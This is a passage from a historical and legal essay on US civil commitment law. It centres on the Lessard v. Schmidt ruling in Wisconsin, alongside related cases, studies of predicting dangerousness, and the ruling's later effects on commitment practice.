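The second row is another of their examples, in which people with paranoia kill at five times the ordinary rate. Detaining all of them on the diagnosis alone would confine 199 harmless people for each killer, and adding the test would cut this to about ten. In a group where one person in five will kill, most of the people confined on the test's result would be killers. The calculation is therefore a very strong argument against screening the public or confining people because of a diagnosis, but a much weaker one against confining someone who has just tried to stab a neighbor. It supports requiring a recent overt act, meaning an act, attempt or threat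 of substantial harm, as the court in Lessard's case would do.

A second test would also help if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. Testing the 5,090 people again would leave about 90 killers and 250 harmless people, or fewer than three harmless people for each killer. But two psychiatrists with the same training who read the same chart are likely to make the same mistakes, so a second medical certificate adds much less than an independent test would.

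Livermore and colleagues thought the state could sometimes confine people for being dangerous, but how many mistaken confinements they would tolerate depended on how serious the harm was and how long confinement would last. They imagined a man with an untreatable delusion that his wife is poisoning him and an 80 percent chance of killing her. They thought the state could confine him if it would also confine a sane person who posed the same risk. If the chance were 40 percent, they would not confine such people for life, because that would mean locking up sixty harmless people to prevent forty homicides. They might accept a year's confinement if it cut the risk to 10 percent. For a man with an 80 percent chance of exposing himself again, they would allow confinement only if a cure was fairly quick and certain.

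### The Baxstrom patients

In 1966 the Supreme Court's ruling in the case of Johnnie Baxstrom unintentionally set up a test of how well psychiatrists predicted danger. Baxstrom was serving a short sentence for assault in New York when a prison doctor certified him as insane, and the state moved him to Dannemora, a Department of Correction hospital for mentally ill prisoners. Officials kept him there after his sentence ended in December 1961. At his commitment hearing he had no lawyer and only a brief chance to ask questions. The judge said he hoped Baxstrom would go to an ordinary hospital, but only the Department of Mental Hygiene could decide that, and it had already refused without hearing from Baxstrom.

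In *Baxstrom v. Herold* (1966), the U.S. Supreme Court held, in an opinion by Chief Justice Warren, that New York had denied Baxstrom the equal protection of the laws. Other people facing civil commitment could ask a jury to decide whether they were mentally ill, and the state could send them to a Department of Correction hospital only after a court had found them dangerous. The state could not deny Baxstrom these protections merely because he was finishing a prison term. A jury freed him in May 1966, and he died during epileptic seizures on June 6.

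New York also had to move 967 other patients from its two hospitals for the criminally insane to 18 civil hospitals, whose staff were afraid of them. Henry Steadman's 1973 paper *Implications from the Baxstrom Experience* reports that only 26 of them, or 2.7 percent, went back to a hospital for the criminally insane over the next four years. After four and a half years, half were still in civil hospitals, about a third were living in the community and 14 percent had died. *The Community Adjustment and Criminal Activity of the Baxstrom Patients* (1972), an earlier report on the group, puts the share in the community at 27 percent.

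Steadman studied 246 of the patients in detail. The hospitals released 121 of them, who spent an average of 28 months in the community. The police arrested 21 of the 121, and courts convicted nine. Three of the convictions were for felonies: grand larceny, robbery and possession of a dangerous weapon. But arrests and convictions miss some violence. About 20 percent of the patients in the study had some record of assault, mostly inside the civil hospitals.

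The psychiatrists had clearly overestimated the danger and held back hundreds of people who could have moved, but the group they approved for transfer was somewhat safer. Steadman compared the Baxstrom patients with 359 whom psychiatrists had approved for transfer in the two years before the ruling. Of the approved patients, 6 percent had a record of assault, and the police rearrested 12 percent of those released, compared with 17 percent of the Baxstrom patients. The approved men were ten years older on average, which may explain much of the difference.

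Most of the patients were transferred to civil hospitals, which then chose whom to release, so these results do not show what happens when a state releases patients without selection. The selection matters less than it might, since Steadman found that the hospitals released patients with a record of assault almost as often as the rest. A more serious limit is that the patients were in their late forties on average and had spent about 14 years in hospitals for the criminally insane. Steadman warned that younger men newly arrived from the criminal courts might behave differently, and he denied that his findings meant such hospitals should close.

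The researchers later looked for a rule that could have identified the violent patients in advance. Of 98 released patients, 14 behaved violently. The best rule they found selected patients who were under 50 and had a more serious criminal record. It selected 36 people, of whom 11 became violent and 25 did not. Although one patient in seven was violent, the rule wrongly selected more than two people for each one it selected correctly, because it was far less accurate than the imaginary test of 1968. Counting the three violent patients it missed, it made 28 mistakes, while predicting that nobody would be violent would have made 14. Which is better depends on how many harmless people one would confine to prevent an assault, not just on the number of mistakes.

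### When illness affects the choice

Psychiatrists had a reply that did not depend on predicting danger. People with heart disease may refuse treatment because they can weigh it up, but some mental illnesses damage that ability. Livermore and colleagues gave a fair description of such a patient, a woman with psychotic depression who can do little but weep. Electric shock treatment would probably help her quickly, but she refuses it because she believes that she is worthless and beyond help. That belief is a symptom of her illness. Respecting her refusal may therefore prolong her illness without respecting any choice she would make if she were well.

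The authors would not have forced shock treatment on a depressed professor who had rejected it years earlier, while he was well, and they accepted that her case was different. They doubted that officials would respect the difference, because a doctor who thinks a treatment desirable will tend to treat any refusal as proof that the patient lacks insight, and then use that to justify overriding the refusal. They also held that most patients understood what the doctor was telling them and disagreed, though they gave no figures to support this.

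Their objection is a good reason to test the capacity to decide separately from the decision itself, for example by asking whether the patient can explain the diagnosis and what would happen without treatment. It doesn't show that capacity is irrelevant. According to *Civil Commitment*, by 1974 twelve states allowed commitment for care or treatment only if the person could not make a responsible decision about it. But courts were wary of the idea, and that year West Virginia's highest court struck down a law of this kind as too vague. Hoffman recounts that the psychiatrists Treffert and Rachlin, also in 1974, told the American Psychiatric Association that a patient's right to treatment might properly outweigh the right to remain free, at least for a while.

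### Alternatives, procedure and time limits

Several of these arguments had become law by then. In *Lake v. Cameron* (1966), the federal appeals court in Washington heard the case of a woman with brain disease who tended to wander and get lost. It told the trial court to look for a less restrictive alternative, one that would serve the purpose of confinement but take away less of her liberty. She might, for instance, carry an identity card so that the police could take her home. Livermore and colleagues, who based one of their cases on hers, agreed that the state could supervise such a woman but not confine her completely.

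The principle was of limited use where no alternatives existed. Ennis noted in 1974 that no court had yet ordered a state to create them, and he warned that without decent homes and services former patients would end up "on park benches" or in shabby hotels. He believed the money was already available. New York had just spent $50 million on two institutions for people with intellectual disabilities. He put the cost at $500,000 a bed, compared with $11,000 for a place in a small hostel, but he counted only the 100 beds in use. Spread over all 1,500 beds, the cost was about $33,000 each, still three times that of the hostel. But these were building costs, and the community mental health centers had already shown that money for buildings does not pay for staff.

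The Supreme Court provided a model for procedure in *In re Gault* (1967). An Arizona judge had sent Gerald Gault, aged 15, to a state school for up to six years over an obscene telephone call, for which an adult would have faced a $50 fine or two months in jail. Arizona defended its informal hearing by arguing that juvenile courts were there to help children. The Court ruled that Gault had the right to be notified of the charges, have a lawyer, question witnesses, and remain silent. *O'Connor v. Donaldson*, a law review comment on a later commitment case, describes how such rulings on criminal justice made federal judges more alert to how states committed mental patients. *Gault* also weakened the argument that a state could confine an adult indefinitely without these protections because it meant to help.

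In 1970 the Court went further and required proof beyond a reasonable doubt in juvenile cases, and lawyers for mental patients wanted the same standard. It fits commitment less well, because a commitment court must often predict what someone will do, whereas a juvenile court decides whether a child did something. Ennis thought a vigorous lawyer could raise a reasonable doubt about almost any commitment, and the error rates of such predictions suggest that he was right.

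California changed its commitment law by statute in 1967, when Governor Ronald Reagan signed the Lanterman-Petris-Short Act, which a Republican and two Democrats had sponsored. The act aimed to end "inappropriate, indefinite, and involuntary commitment", and it no longer allowed commitment solely because a person needed treatment. The police or certain professionals could hold someone for 72 hours if mental illness made that person dangerous or gravely disabled, meaning unable to provide for basic needs such as food, clothing and shelter. The hospital could then keep the patient for 14 more days, after which it had to release him unless he agreed to stay or met one of a few further conditions. Critics soon blamed the act for a rise in the number of mentally ill people booked into jails.

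Wrong predictions do much less harm when holds are short. If California had held all 4,995 harmless people in the 1968 example for three days, they would have lost about 41 years of liberty in total, compared with about 150,000 years if it had held them for thirty years. Ennis wrote that only California had set an absolute time limit, but the limit did not apply to everyone. A court could appoint a conservator, a guardian who could keep a gravely disabled person in a locked hospital. The conservatorship ended after a year, but the court could renew it each year for as long as the disability lasted. The important change was that the state had to make its case again to keep holding patients, instead of leaving them to seek their own release.

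### What staffing standards cost

Birnbaum's right to treatment first succeeded in *Rouse v. Cameron* (1966), when the appeals court in Washington found such a right in a local statute. The victory was modest because a hospital had to show only a genuine effort to help the patient. When the case went back to the lower court, that court found the treatment adequate despite expert testimony that it fell well short of professional standards. The American Psychiatric Association still objected to judges' involvement, declaring in 1967 that doctors should decide whether treatment was adequate. Livermore and colleagues had the opposite worry, arguing that if treatment made confinement lawful, a state could confine anyone it was willing to treat.

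A stronger ruling came from Alabama, which spent less per resident of its mental institutions than any other state. Neier (2019), who headed the American Civil Liberties Union in 1971, recalls that George Dean, an Alabama lawyer representing employees of the state's mental health system, asked him for help that year. The resulting case, *Wyatt v. Stickney*, covered more than 5,000 patients at Bryce Hospital in Tuscaloosa. Judge Frank Johnson ruled in 1971 that confining people for treatment and then failing to treat them "violates the very fundamentals of due process." The state's mental health commissioner, Stonewall Stickney, had conceded that patients had a right to treatment.

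Johnson then set detailed standards for all of Alabama's state mental institutions, requiring humane surroundings, enough staff and an individual treatment plan for each patient. He rejected the higher staffing ratios a Harvard psychiatrist had recommended. Employees had good reason to like such standards because they protected jobs. Their national union later joined the American Association on Mental Deficiency's *Brief for Amici Curiae*, which argued to the Supreme Court that judges could define and enforce minimum standards of treatment.

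But a state can meet a staffing ratio either by hiring more people or by having fewer patients. Johnson ordered the state to meet his standards but did not provide for releasing patients if it failed, which Birnbaum thought a weakness. The order still gave Alabama a new reason to discharge people, because better staffing made each hospital patient more expensive, and under the Medicaid exclusion the state still paid the whole bill for most working-age adults. Ennis expected right-to-treatment cases to make patient numbers fall faster. Birnbaum had wanted the threat of release to bring more money into the hospitals, but after *Wyatt* a state could save more than before by moving patients out.

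## What Lessard v. Schmidt decided, 1971 to 1972

Alberta Lessard was a former school teacher whose case brought these arguments before a federal court in Wisconsin. Harris recounts in *Defining What It Means to Care* that Lessard thought someone was at her door and lowered herself from a second-story window of her apartment building. She landed safely, but a witness called the police. Lessard insisted she had not been trying to kill herself, but the officers did not believe her.

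### Twenty-six days before a full hearing

The officers took her to the mental health center on October 29, 1971. On November 1 they repeated their allegations to Judge Christ Seraphim of the Milwaukee County Court, who let the center keep her for ten more days. On November 4 a doctor reported that she had schizophrenia and recommended permanent commitment. Seraphim ordered that two physicians examine her and that she be held for another ten days. He extended the detention on November 12. According to Sprecher, nobody told Lessard, or anyone who might have acted for her, about these proceedings.

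Seraphim interviewed her at the center on November 5 without warning her first. He told her that two doctors would examine her and asked whether she wanted her own doctor to examine her too, but she had none. He then appointed an attorney, Daniel Noonan, as her guardian ad litem, someone a court chooses to look after a person's interests during a case.

Lessard found her own lawyers on November 9 or 10. According to Harris, the hospital was drugging her by force when she telephoned Milwaukee Legal Services. Robert Blondis and Thomas Dixon took her case, and on November 12 they filed a class action in federal court on behalf of every adult Wisconsin was holding under its commitment laws.

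At two in the afternoon on November 15, Lessard learned that her commitment hearing would begin at 8:30 the next morning. The notice gave only the date, time and place. At the hearing, Noonan recommended a postponement so that her lawyer could appear, though he stressed that this was his own decision. When Lessard protested at spending another ten days in the institution, he told her that if the judge said ten days, "you are stuck with it". He did not ask Seraphim to release her in the meantime or to set an earlier date. Lessard herself asked to go home, and Seraphim refused.

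The full hearing took place on November 24, which was 26 days after the police picked her up. One of the officers and three physicians testified. Kevin Kennedy, a psychiatrist at the hospital, said that she had no suicidal tendencies that day and that he knew of no plans she had to harm anyone else. All the evidence that she had attempted suicide was hearsay, meaning witnesses repeated what other people had told them. Lessard offered to see a doctor as an outpatient if she could go home. Seraphim committed her for thirty days and gave no reason except that he found her mentally ill.

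The transcript gives some idea of what influenced him. He relied heavily on the doctors' opinions and mentioned a past conviction for telephone calls to Marquette University, but Sprecher found no evidence of that conviction in the record. The only other evidence was Lessard's belief that Communists had infiltrated the National Education Association. Sprecher remarked that other people shared this belief and that nobody seemed to have accused them of being mentally ill.

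The hospital let her go home three days later on what it called parole, but the court kept extending the commitment order a month at a time. Wisconsin law therefore still presumed her incompetent, and for a year the hospital could summarily take her back if it became "unsafe or improper" for her to remain at large.

### How the law allowed 145 days

Lessard waited much less time than Wisconsin law permitted. The police could have someone held for five days if the person was violent or threatened violence and seemed dangerous. A court could add ten days if safety appeared to require it, and then thirty more, which it could extend to ninety. A patient could therefore be held for 105 days without a hearing. Asking for a jury trial could add another forty days, for a total of 145.

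A judge could also withhold notice of the hearing if giving notice would be "injurious or without advantage" to the patient. The 145 days were a legal maximum, and Sprecher gave no figures on how long patients usually waited.

### Commitment compared with prison

On October 18, 1972, Sprecher and two district judges, Reynolds and Gordon, ruled that Wisconsin's commitment procedure was unconstitutional. The state's first argument was that a federal court should not interfere in a pending state case. The judges replied that the Supreme Court had restricted such interference mainly in criminal prosecutions. They added that Lessard had received no written notice of any case when she sued, and that Wisconsin might not have let her appeal.

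Sprecher rejected two arguments for giving mental patients less protection than criminal defendants. The first was that the state offered them treatment in return. He answered that many mental illnesses were untreatable and that long involuntary stays could make patients worse. His more basic objection was that the state should not treat anyone against their will until it had proved that it could lawfully confine them. The second argument was that commitment was a civil matter. The Supreme Court had already rejected that argument for juvenile courts in *Gault*, and Sprecher saw no reason to accept it for commitment.

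He then listed what a patient could lose. Wisconsin presumed that anyone in a mental hospital, even a voluntary patient, was incompetent unless proven otherwise. People a court had found mentally ill could not vote, drive or serve on a jury. They faced limits on making contracts and suing, and the nurses, dentists and attorneys among them faced restrictions on their licenses. In some respects, such as driving, a patient lost more than a convicted criminal.

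These losses were serious, but the legislature had imposed them and could have repealed them. Better hearings would protect people who should never have been committed, but anyone properly committed would still lose the right to vote.

The stigma of psychiatric treatment was harder to remove by law. Sprecher alluded to Senator Thomas Eagleton, who had given up his candidacy for vice president that summer after news of his psychiatric treatment came out. He also quoted Ennis, who had told a Senate subcommittee that in the job market "it is better to be an ex-felon than ex-patient," but he gave no employment figures to support this.

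### Did the hospitals kill people?

Sprecher thought the higher risk of death was perhaps the most serious harm. In 1966, 91.8 of every 1,000 resident mental patients died, compared with 9.5 of every 1,000 people in the general population. The figures for Wisconsin were 85.1 and 9.7. He conceded that older patients might account for part of the difference, but he did not estimate how much.

He took the figures from *Pennsylvania Experiment in Due Process* by Furman and Conners (1969), who had drafted a bill to give patients in Pennsylvania an enforceable right to treatment. They did not adjust the rates for age, and they admitted that the reasons for the difference were "not known with certainty", but they cited a doctor's testimony that patients were much more likely to die than people of the same age outside the hospitals.

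Figures in Hefferin and Wilner's *Opinions About Geriatric Patients in Public Mental Hospitals* allow a rough adjustment for age. In 1965 people aged 65 and over made up about 30 percent of hospital residents and died at a rate of about 235 per 1,000, four times the rate for that age group in the general population. They therefore accounted for roughly three quarters of all deaths in the hospitals. The table shows the number of deaths expected among people outside the hospitals if they had the same mix of ages as the patients.

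| Age group | Share of hospital residents | Deaths per 1,000 in hospital | Deaths per 1,000 outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 and over | 30% | 235 | 59 |
| Under 65 | 70% | 30 | 9.5 (assumed) |
| All, with the hospitals' mix of ages | 100% | 92 | 24 |

The assumed figure of 9.5 is the death rate for the whole population. It is too high for people under 65 in general, but the patients under 65 were mostly middle-aged or older. A federal survey published by the CDC found that the median age of mental hospital patients was 54. On this assumption, patients died at nearly four times the rate expected for their ages, rather than nearly ten times. The result does not depend much on the guess, since the ratio would be 4.3 with a figure of 5 and 3.5 with a figure of 12.

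Patients also differed from other people of the same age because hospitals admitted many who were already dying. The Senate Special Committee on Aging reported that more than 30 percent of people admitted at 65 or over died within a year. If four dying people use the same bed in turn for three months each, that bed accounts for four deaths a year, even if their care is perfect.

Mental illness was also associated with a higher risk of death. *The Mortality Experience of a Population with Psychiatric Illness* found that people who had received psychiatric care, either in hospitals or as outpatients, were two and a half to three times as likely to die as a comparable population. Because the study combined the two groups, the risk for outpatients alone may have been lower. But if it was close to that, confinement explains only a modest part of the fourfold difference.

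The hospitals probably caused some deaths. *Death and deinstitutionalization* followed the patients of a state hospital while it was emptying rapidly, and found that the death rate fell among those aged 65 and over who remained. Deaths from pneumonia fell most, while the death rate from cancer hardly changed. One would expect this if less crowded wards and more attention from staff were saving lives, since neither would do much to prevent cancer deaths.

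Sprecher blamed the shortage of doctors in particular, but his own figures barely support this. Wisconsin had one physician for every 175 patients, while the median state had one for every 102. Yet patients in Wisconsin died at a slightly lower rate than patients nationwide. They may have been younger or healthier, but the figures do not show whether they were.

Sprecher concluded that people have at least as much interest in avoiding commitment as in avoiding a criminal conviction. The loss of liberty and civil rights could support that conclusion without a tenfold difference in death rates. The death rates were a better argument for what Furman and Conners wanted. If poor care was killing patients, the direct remedy was better care, and a fairer hearing would not help a patient whom the court then sent to the same ward.

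### Deadlines and notice

The Supreme Court had held in *Boddie v. Connecticut* (1971) that a state must offer people a hearing before it takes away significant property. Sprecher reasoned that liberty mattered even more. He allowed the state to detain someone without a prior hearing only in an emergency, when the person threatened violence to themselves or others. The state could then hold them only until it could arrange a hearing before a neutral judge on whether there was probable cause for the detention, and for no more than 48 hours. Nobody could waive the detained person's attendance at the hearing.

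Some people argued that notice and a hearing at this stage might harm the patient. Sprecher replied that nobody had yet established that the person needed to be in a hospital. He also thought even a short detention could do lasting damage through stigma and the shock of being locked up. The first hearing could be fairly informal, since there was little time to gather evidence, but it did not satisfy the Constitution if the person had no lawyer or was too heavily medicated to take part.

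A full hearing had to follow within ten to fourteen days of the detention, to give psychiatrists time to examine the patient and the patient time to prepare a defense. Lessard's examinations had been interviews of ten or fifteen minutes, and Sprecher saw no reason why doctors could not conduct them within two or three days. If a hospital had too few staff to examine a patient within two weeks, he added, it was difficult to see how staying there could benefit the patient. This is a good argument against a hospital that claims to be providing treatment, but it is weaker when the aim is to prevent suicide, because a hospital without the staff for a thorough examination may still be able to keep someone alive.

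The patient also had to receive notice early enough to prepare. The notice had to explain the basis for the detention, the legal standard for commitment and the right to a jury trial. It also had to name the examining doctors and other witnesses for commitment, and summarize what they would say. Wisconsin's statute already provided for juries. An attempt to abolish them in 1947 followed a legislative committee's complaint that juries too often refused to commit people when medical experts thought it appropriate.

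### A lawyer who argues for the patient

Wisconsin argued that a guardian ad litem, who had to be an attorney, gave patients all the legal help they needed. But the law left the appointment to the judge, and guardians did not see themselves as defense lawyers. Sprecher cited a 1967 study of Wisconsin by Dix, which found that guardians almost always decided for themselves what was best for the patient and pursued it, whatever the patient wanted. Noonan's conduct fit that description. The court held that patients had a right to a lawyer who would act as their advocate, and that the state must provide one to anyone who could not afford it.

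Sprecher supported this with a 1971 study by Gupta of 55 cases in New York. Lawyers sought their client's discharge in 18 of them, and 12 of those clients went free, seven by court order and five because a psychiatrist discharged them. In the other 37 cases, only one patient went free. The difference is large, but lawyers may have fought hardest for the patients with the strongest cases, and Gupta acknowledged that the results could have other explanations. Even so, the study showed that some patients the state wanted to confine did not have to stay once somebody argued for them.

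The lawyer had to be available at the first hearing, with enough time beforehand to prepare, and had to see every report the state would use at the commitment hearing.

### Danger and a recent overt act

The Wisconsin statute did not explicitly require proof of danger at the final hearing. But earlier in 1972, the Supreme Court had remarked in *Humphrey v. Cady* that the state's definition of mental illness implied that a person could be committed only if their potential for doing harm was "great enough to justify such a massive curtailment of liberty." Sprecher adopted this reading, so he did not have to decide whether the statute was unconstitutionally vague.

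He then made the requirement much stricter. The state had to prove an extreme likelihood that the person, if not confined, would do immediate harm to themselves or others, and it had to base this on a recent overt act, attempt or threat of substantial harm. The Supreme Court's remark was much less strict. Weighing the potential harm against the loss of liberty could justify confining someone for a moderate risk that they would kill, or for a serious danger that was still some weeks away.

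Requiring an act was practical because witnesses can describe what someone did, and a judge can test their accounts more easily than a forecast. But the rule would delay action in some cases. If an earlier relapse had ended in violence, a family that recognized the early signs of another might have to wait for a new threat or attempt.

The state could commit someone who had attempted suicide only if it showed that the person was mentally ill and still in immediate danger of further self-harm at the time of the hearing. By this standard, Kennedy's testimony should have ended Lessard's case, whatever had happened at the window.

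Sprecher compared mental patients with people who were physically ill and could refuse to enter a hospital. He thought mental patients should have the same choice unless the state could prove that their illness made them unable to decide. He added that refusing treatment could be rational, given the stigma and the disruption to work and family life. The court still required proof of danger in every case, although this passage seems to allow committing someone who cannot decide. Sprecher did not say whether a person too ill to find food or shelter, but who had not attempted or threatened anything, met the requirement of a recent act.

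### How certain the judge had to be

The Wisconsin Supreme Court had allowed juries to commit people on a preponderance of the evidence, meaning the case for commitment only had to be more likely true than not. Sprecher pointed out that the government needed "clear, unequivocal, and convincing evidence" to deport someone, who could still work, marry and live with their family afterward. He reasoned that commitment should require at least as much proof. He chose the strictest standard, proof beyond a reasonable doubt, mainly because the U.S. Supreme Court had required it in juvenile cases in 1970, even though juvenile proceedings were confidential and left a child's civil rights intact. Commitment was public enough to cause stigma and took away the patient's civil rights.

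A prediction of danger can seldom meet that standard. Even if the accurate test that Livermore and colleagues imagined were used on a group where one person in five would kill, about one in six of the people it identified as dangerous would be harmless. Many jurors would call that a reasonable doubt.

Sprecher discussed a compromise that another federal judge, Simon Sobeloff, had proposed in 1971 for a different kind of confinement. Sobeloff would have required proof beyond a reasonable doubt of disputed facts, including any incidents the psychiatrists relied on, but only clear and convincing evidence that the person was dangerous. This would have suited commitment well, because the state would have had to be nearly certain that a man had attacked his brother but could have been less certain that he would do it again.

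The court instead required proof beyond a reasonable doubt of "all facts necessary" for finding someone mentally ill and dangerous. This standard appears to cover the prediction of danger as well as past facts, because Sprecher wrote at the end of the opinion that the state must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the patient is both ill and dangerous. The phrase "all facts necessary" could also be read as covering only past facts, which would bring the standard close to Sobeloff's proposal.

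### Alternatives to the hospital

Sprecher held that even when a person was proven ill and dangerous, a court should order full-time hospitalization only as a last resort. In *Lake v. Cameron* the appeals court in Washington had required the state to explore alternatives, and Sprecher spelled out what that involved. Whoever recommended hospitalization had to prove which alternatives were available, which ones they had investigated, and why those were unsuitable. He listed outpatient care, hospital treatment only by day or only by night, a nursing home, a community clinic, help at home, and the custody of a friend or relative.

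The court placed the burden of investigating alternatives on the person seeking commitment, since a patient locked in a ward could hardly investigate nursing homes. In Lessard's case the investigation could have been short, because she had offered to accept outpatient treatment. Seraphim rejected her offer without explaining why.

### What patients told their psychiatrists

The patients' lawyers argued that the constitutional privilege against self-incrimination should apply to commitment. Sprecher agreed that a patient's words could lead to the loss of his liberty, but he thought it would be ludicrous if a seriously ill person missed out on effective treatment because a lawyer had told him to say nothing. He therefore required both the patient's lawyer and the psychiatrist to explain that the interview concerned the patient's mental condition, that his statements might lead to commitment,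 and that he did not have to speak. If the patient then spoke willingly, the state could use what he said.

The court presumed that a patient who heard his rights in simple terms had understood them. If his illness had prevented him from understanding, the state could still use his statements to show that he was ill, although it also had to prove that he was dangerous. The warning therefore gave the least protection to the most confused patients.

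Hearsay caused less disagreement. The state's lawyers conceded that courts should avoid it wherever possible, and Sprecher held that the ordinary rules of evidence applied. Together with the requirement of a recent act, this made commitment considerably harder. A doctor could no longer just report that a patient had threatened his mother. Unless one of the usual exceptions applied, the mother or another witness would have to describe the threat in court, perhaps in front of the patient.

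### What the court left open and what it ordered

The court did not decide whether patients could have a lawyer present during the psychiatric interview. Sprecher was not sure that this would help patients enough to justify disrupting the conversation, and he let the state try to show that recording the interview and giving the defense a written account would work equally well. He also did not rule on whether patients could choose an independent psychiatrist to examine them, because Seraphim had offered Lessard's lawyer an independent evaluation and the lawyer had refused it. The right to treatment was not before the court, though Sprecher noted that it would be difficult to enforce.

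Lessard won a declaration that her commitment was invalid and an injunction against any further extensions. The court gave Wisconsin 90 days to review its procedures and the cases of the other patients in the class, and then report on what it had done. The state could change patients to voluntary status, release them, or seek new commitment orders at hearings that followed the court's rules. Sprecher expected that many patients would prove to be "properly institutionalized". The court did not enter a formal judgment until nine months after the opinion.

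Sprecher wrote that Wisconsin "should aid these patients in readjustment to society" with help from state social agencies, and suggested daytime release and halfway houses. He set no budget for this, did not require the state to create any places, and did not make release depend on whether a patient had somewhere to live. This was partly because the lawyers had challenged how the state committed people, not what it provided for them. The duty to consider alternatives did not require the state to create places either, since it covered only available alternatives. If a town had no halfway house, a dangerous patient who could have lived in one might still go to the hospital, and a patient who was not dangerous would go free without a place to stay.

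## How the ruling spread and how much it changed, 1973 to 1985

After the ruling, county lawyers in Wisconsin had to review about 8,000 commitments. Robert Blondis, one of Lessard's lawyers, remembered the result as chaos when he spoke to Meg Kissinger for her 2011 story in the Milwaukee *Journal Sentinel*. A reader copied the story below Pete Earley's blog post *Dangerousness*. The state appealed after the court entered its judgment in 1973.

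### Two trips to the Supreme Court

The Supreme Court sent the case back twice, both times without deciding whether patients had the rights Sprecher had described. In January 1974 it objected to the form of the judgment. The district court had entered judgment in a single sentence, "in accordance with the Opinion", but federal rules require an injunction to be specific. The three judges responded later that year with a long *Order of Judgment*.

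In 1972 the state had to show an "extreme likelihood" of immediate harm, but the new order required it to show "imminent dangerousness". The new phrase described how soon the harm would come, but no longer how probable it had to be. The change probably made little difference, because the state still had to prove the danger beyond a reasonable doubt. The order also made clear that this standard of proof applied to the prediction of danger as well as to past facts, which the 1972 opinion had left uncertain.

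The 48-hour limit for holding the first hearing now excluded weekends and holidays. The police had picked Lessard up on a Friday afternoon, so the order would have required a hearing by Tuesday afternoon. Patients had to get at least 96 hours' notice of the full hearing, whereas Lessard had gotten less than 19. They could refuse drugs that left them unable to prepare a defense and talk to a lawyer before anyone asked them to sign a voluntary commitment form.

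In 1975 the Supreme Court sent the case back again because of its new decision in *Huffman v. Pursue*. Federal courts already had to stay out of pending state prosecutions, and *Huffman* extended that rule to civil cases closely related to criminal law. Sprecher replied in May 1976 that commitment was not such a case, because Wisconsin's law existed to provide care and treatment. In 1972 he had argued at length that patients needed the protections of criminal defendants. The two positions are compatible, since a person can lose as much in a commitment hearing as in a prosecution, even if the hearing doesn't serve the criminal law. But he also said that the statute required no showing of danger to society, which is harder to reconcile with his having earlier read a danger requirement into it. Judge Gordon did not join that part of the opinion, but he agreed to reinstate the judgment on narrower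 grounds, including that the federal court had not interrupted any state case.

The Supreme Court therefore never endorsed *Lessard*, which was binding only in Wisconsin. Kissinger wrongly wrote that the Court endorsed the ruling and made the new standard national law.

### New laws in Wisconsin and other states

Two other Supreme Court cases set the national rules. In *O'Connor v. Donaldson* (1975), the Court held that a state may not simply confine a harmless person who can live safely outside a hospital, alone or with help. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the Court required "clear and convincing evidence" for commitment but declined to require proof beyond a reasonable doubt nationwide. *The Pendulum Swings from Deinstitutionalization to Expanded Civil Commitment* (2026) treats *Addington* as part of the same trend toward limiting state power.

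Wisconsin's legislature replaced the old law before the appeals ended. According to Treffert (1999), in *The MacArthur Coercion Studies*, the new law allowed commitment on only two grounds, imminent physical danger to oneself and to others. It also provided for prompt hearings, limited the length of commitments, and required the least restrictive alternative. The legislature later added grave disability as a third ground, still defined by physical harm. Darold Treffert, a psychiatrist who ran the state's Winnebago Mental Health Institute, became the ruling's best-known critic, but he had tried to get the old law revised before Lessard sued, and he agreed that it was too vague.

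Other states followed, though it is hard to say how many did so because of *Lessard*. According to an article in National Review, almost every state adopted the dangerousness standard in part or in whole. Earley writes that 35 states and the District of Columbia had amended their commitment laws by 1995, but that number matches Treffert's count of places with outpatient commitment, which is a different measure. By 1999, according to Treffert, every state allowed commitment for danger to oneself, danger to others and grave disability. Some states had changed their standards before *Lessard*. California passed its law in 1967, and officials in Michigan were applying a test of danger by November 1971.

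States were more selective about the ruling's procedures. The Treatment Advocacy Center, a group that campaigns for court-ordered treatment, notes that few states gave patients a right to silence or required proof beyond a reasonable doubt. These were the parts of the ruling that would have made commitment hardest to obtain. A state could adopt a dangerousness standard and still win most commitment cases with a doctor's account of an interview and a lower burden of proof.

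### What happened in the courtrooms

Some Milwaukee judges at first refused to follow the ruling. One wrote that giving up *parens patriae* "must lead to preposterous and barbarous results", because the state could no longer hospitalize someone who urgently needed care and could not make decisions about it, unless that person was also dangerous.

Elsewhere the resistance was less open. Parry, Turkheimer and Hundley (1992), in *A Comparison of Commitment and Recommitment Hearings*, reviewed the research that the new laws had prompted and found that hearings rarely met the legal requirements. Lawyers had little experience of mental health law and came poorly prepared. Sprecher had counted on them to test the state's evidence, which they could not do without reading the file. In California, according to *Empirical Analyses of Civil Commitment* (1977), the legal grounds that officials invoked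 varied substantially from one stage of a commitment to the next. One would expect this if officials first decided that someone needed a hospital and then looked for a legal ground to justify it.

In *Almost a Revolution* (1994), Appelbaum examined the previous 25 years of legal reforms and concluded that less had changed than almost anyone had predicted. Judges, lawyers, doctors and families often set the law aside when it conflicted with their belief that serious mental illness needs treatment. In a 1997 article of the same name, he found signs of the same thing in other countries, though with much less data. Treffert cites a study of one judge whose decisions followed *parens patriae* more closely than the police power, and who gave weight to whether the family wanted commitment.

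If Appelbaum is right, the new laws harmed fewer people than their critics feared and protected fewer than their drafters hoped. But whether a court bent the law depended on who was in the courtroom, and a determined lawyer could still hold a judge to its terms. In 1981 a Milwaukee court heard the case of a man with schizophrenia who was in jail, would not eat or wash, and had been seen eating feces. The public defender got the doctor to concede that eating feces once would not invariably harm a person, and the court dismissed the case. After two more arrests, the man went to a state hospital on a disorderly conduct charge, and a drug that had helped him before helped him again.

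Milwaukee's totals also suggest a large change. The county granted more than 1,200 commitment petitions in the year before Lessard's suit and 74 in 2010, a fall of about 94 percent. Commitments would probably have dropped steeply under any law, because the county's public psychiatric beds fell by 84 percent over roughly the same period, from 1,609 to 262. The totals also leave out the many patients who agreed to treatment in exchange for going home.

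Dane County, which includes Madison, had several substitutes of this kind. In 1996, according to Treffert, 373 of its 1,537 seriously ill patients were under an order to take medication, but only 119 of these orders were civil commitments. Most of the others were settlement agreements or protective placements, a form of guardianship that the legislature had intended mainly for elderly and developmentally disabled people. *Civil Commitment in Dane County, Wisconsin*, which compared the years before and after the 1975 reform, found that the reform's effects varied by year and by provision. The researchers thought that changes in who paid for mental health services were pivotal.

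### "Dying with their rights on"

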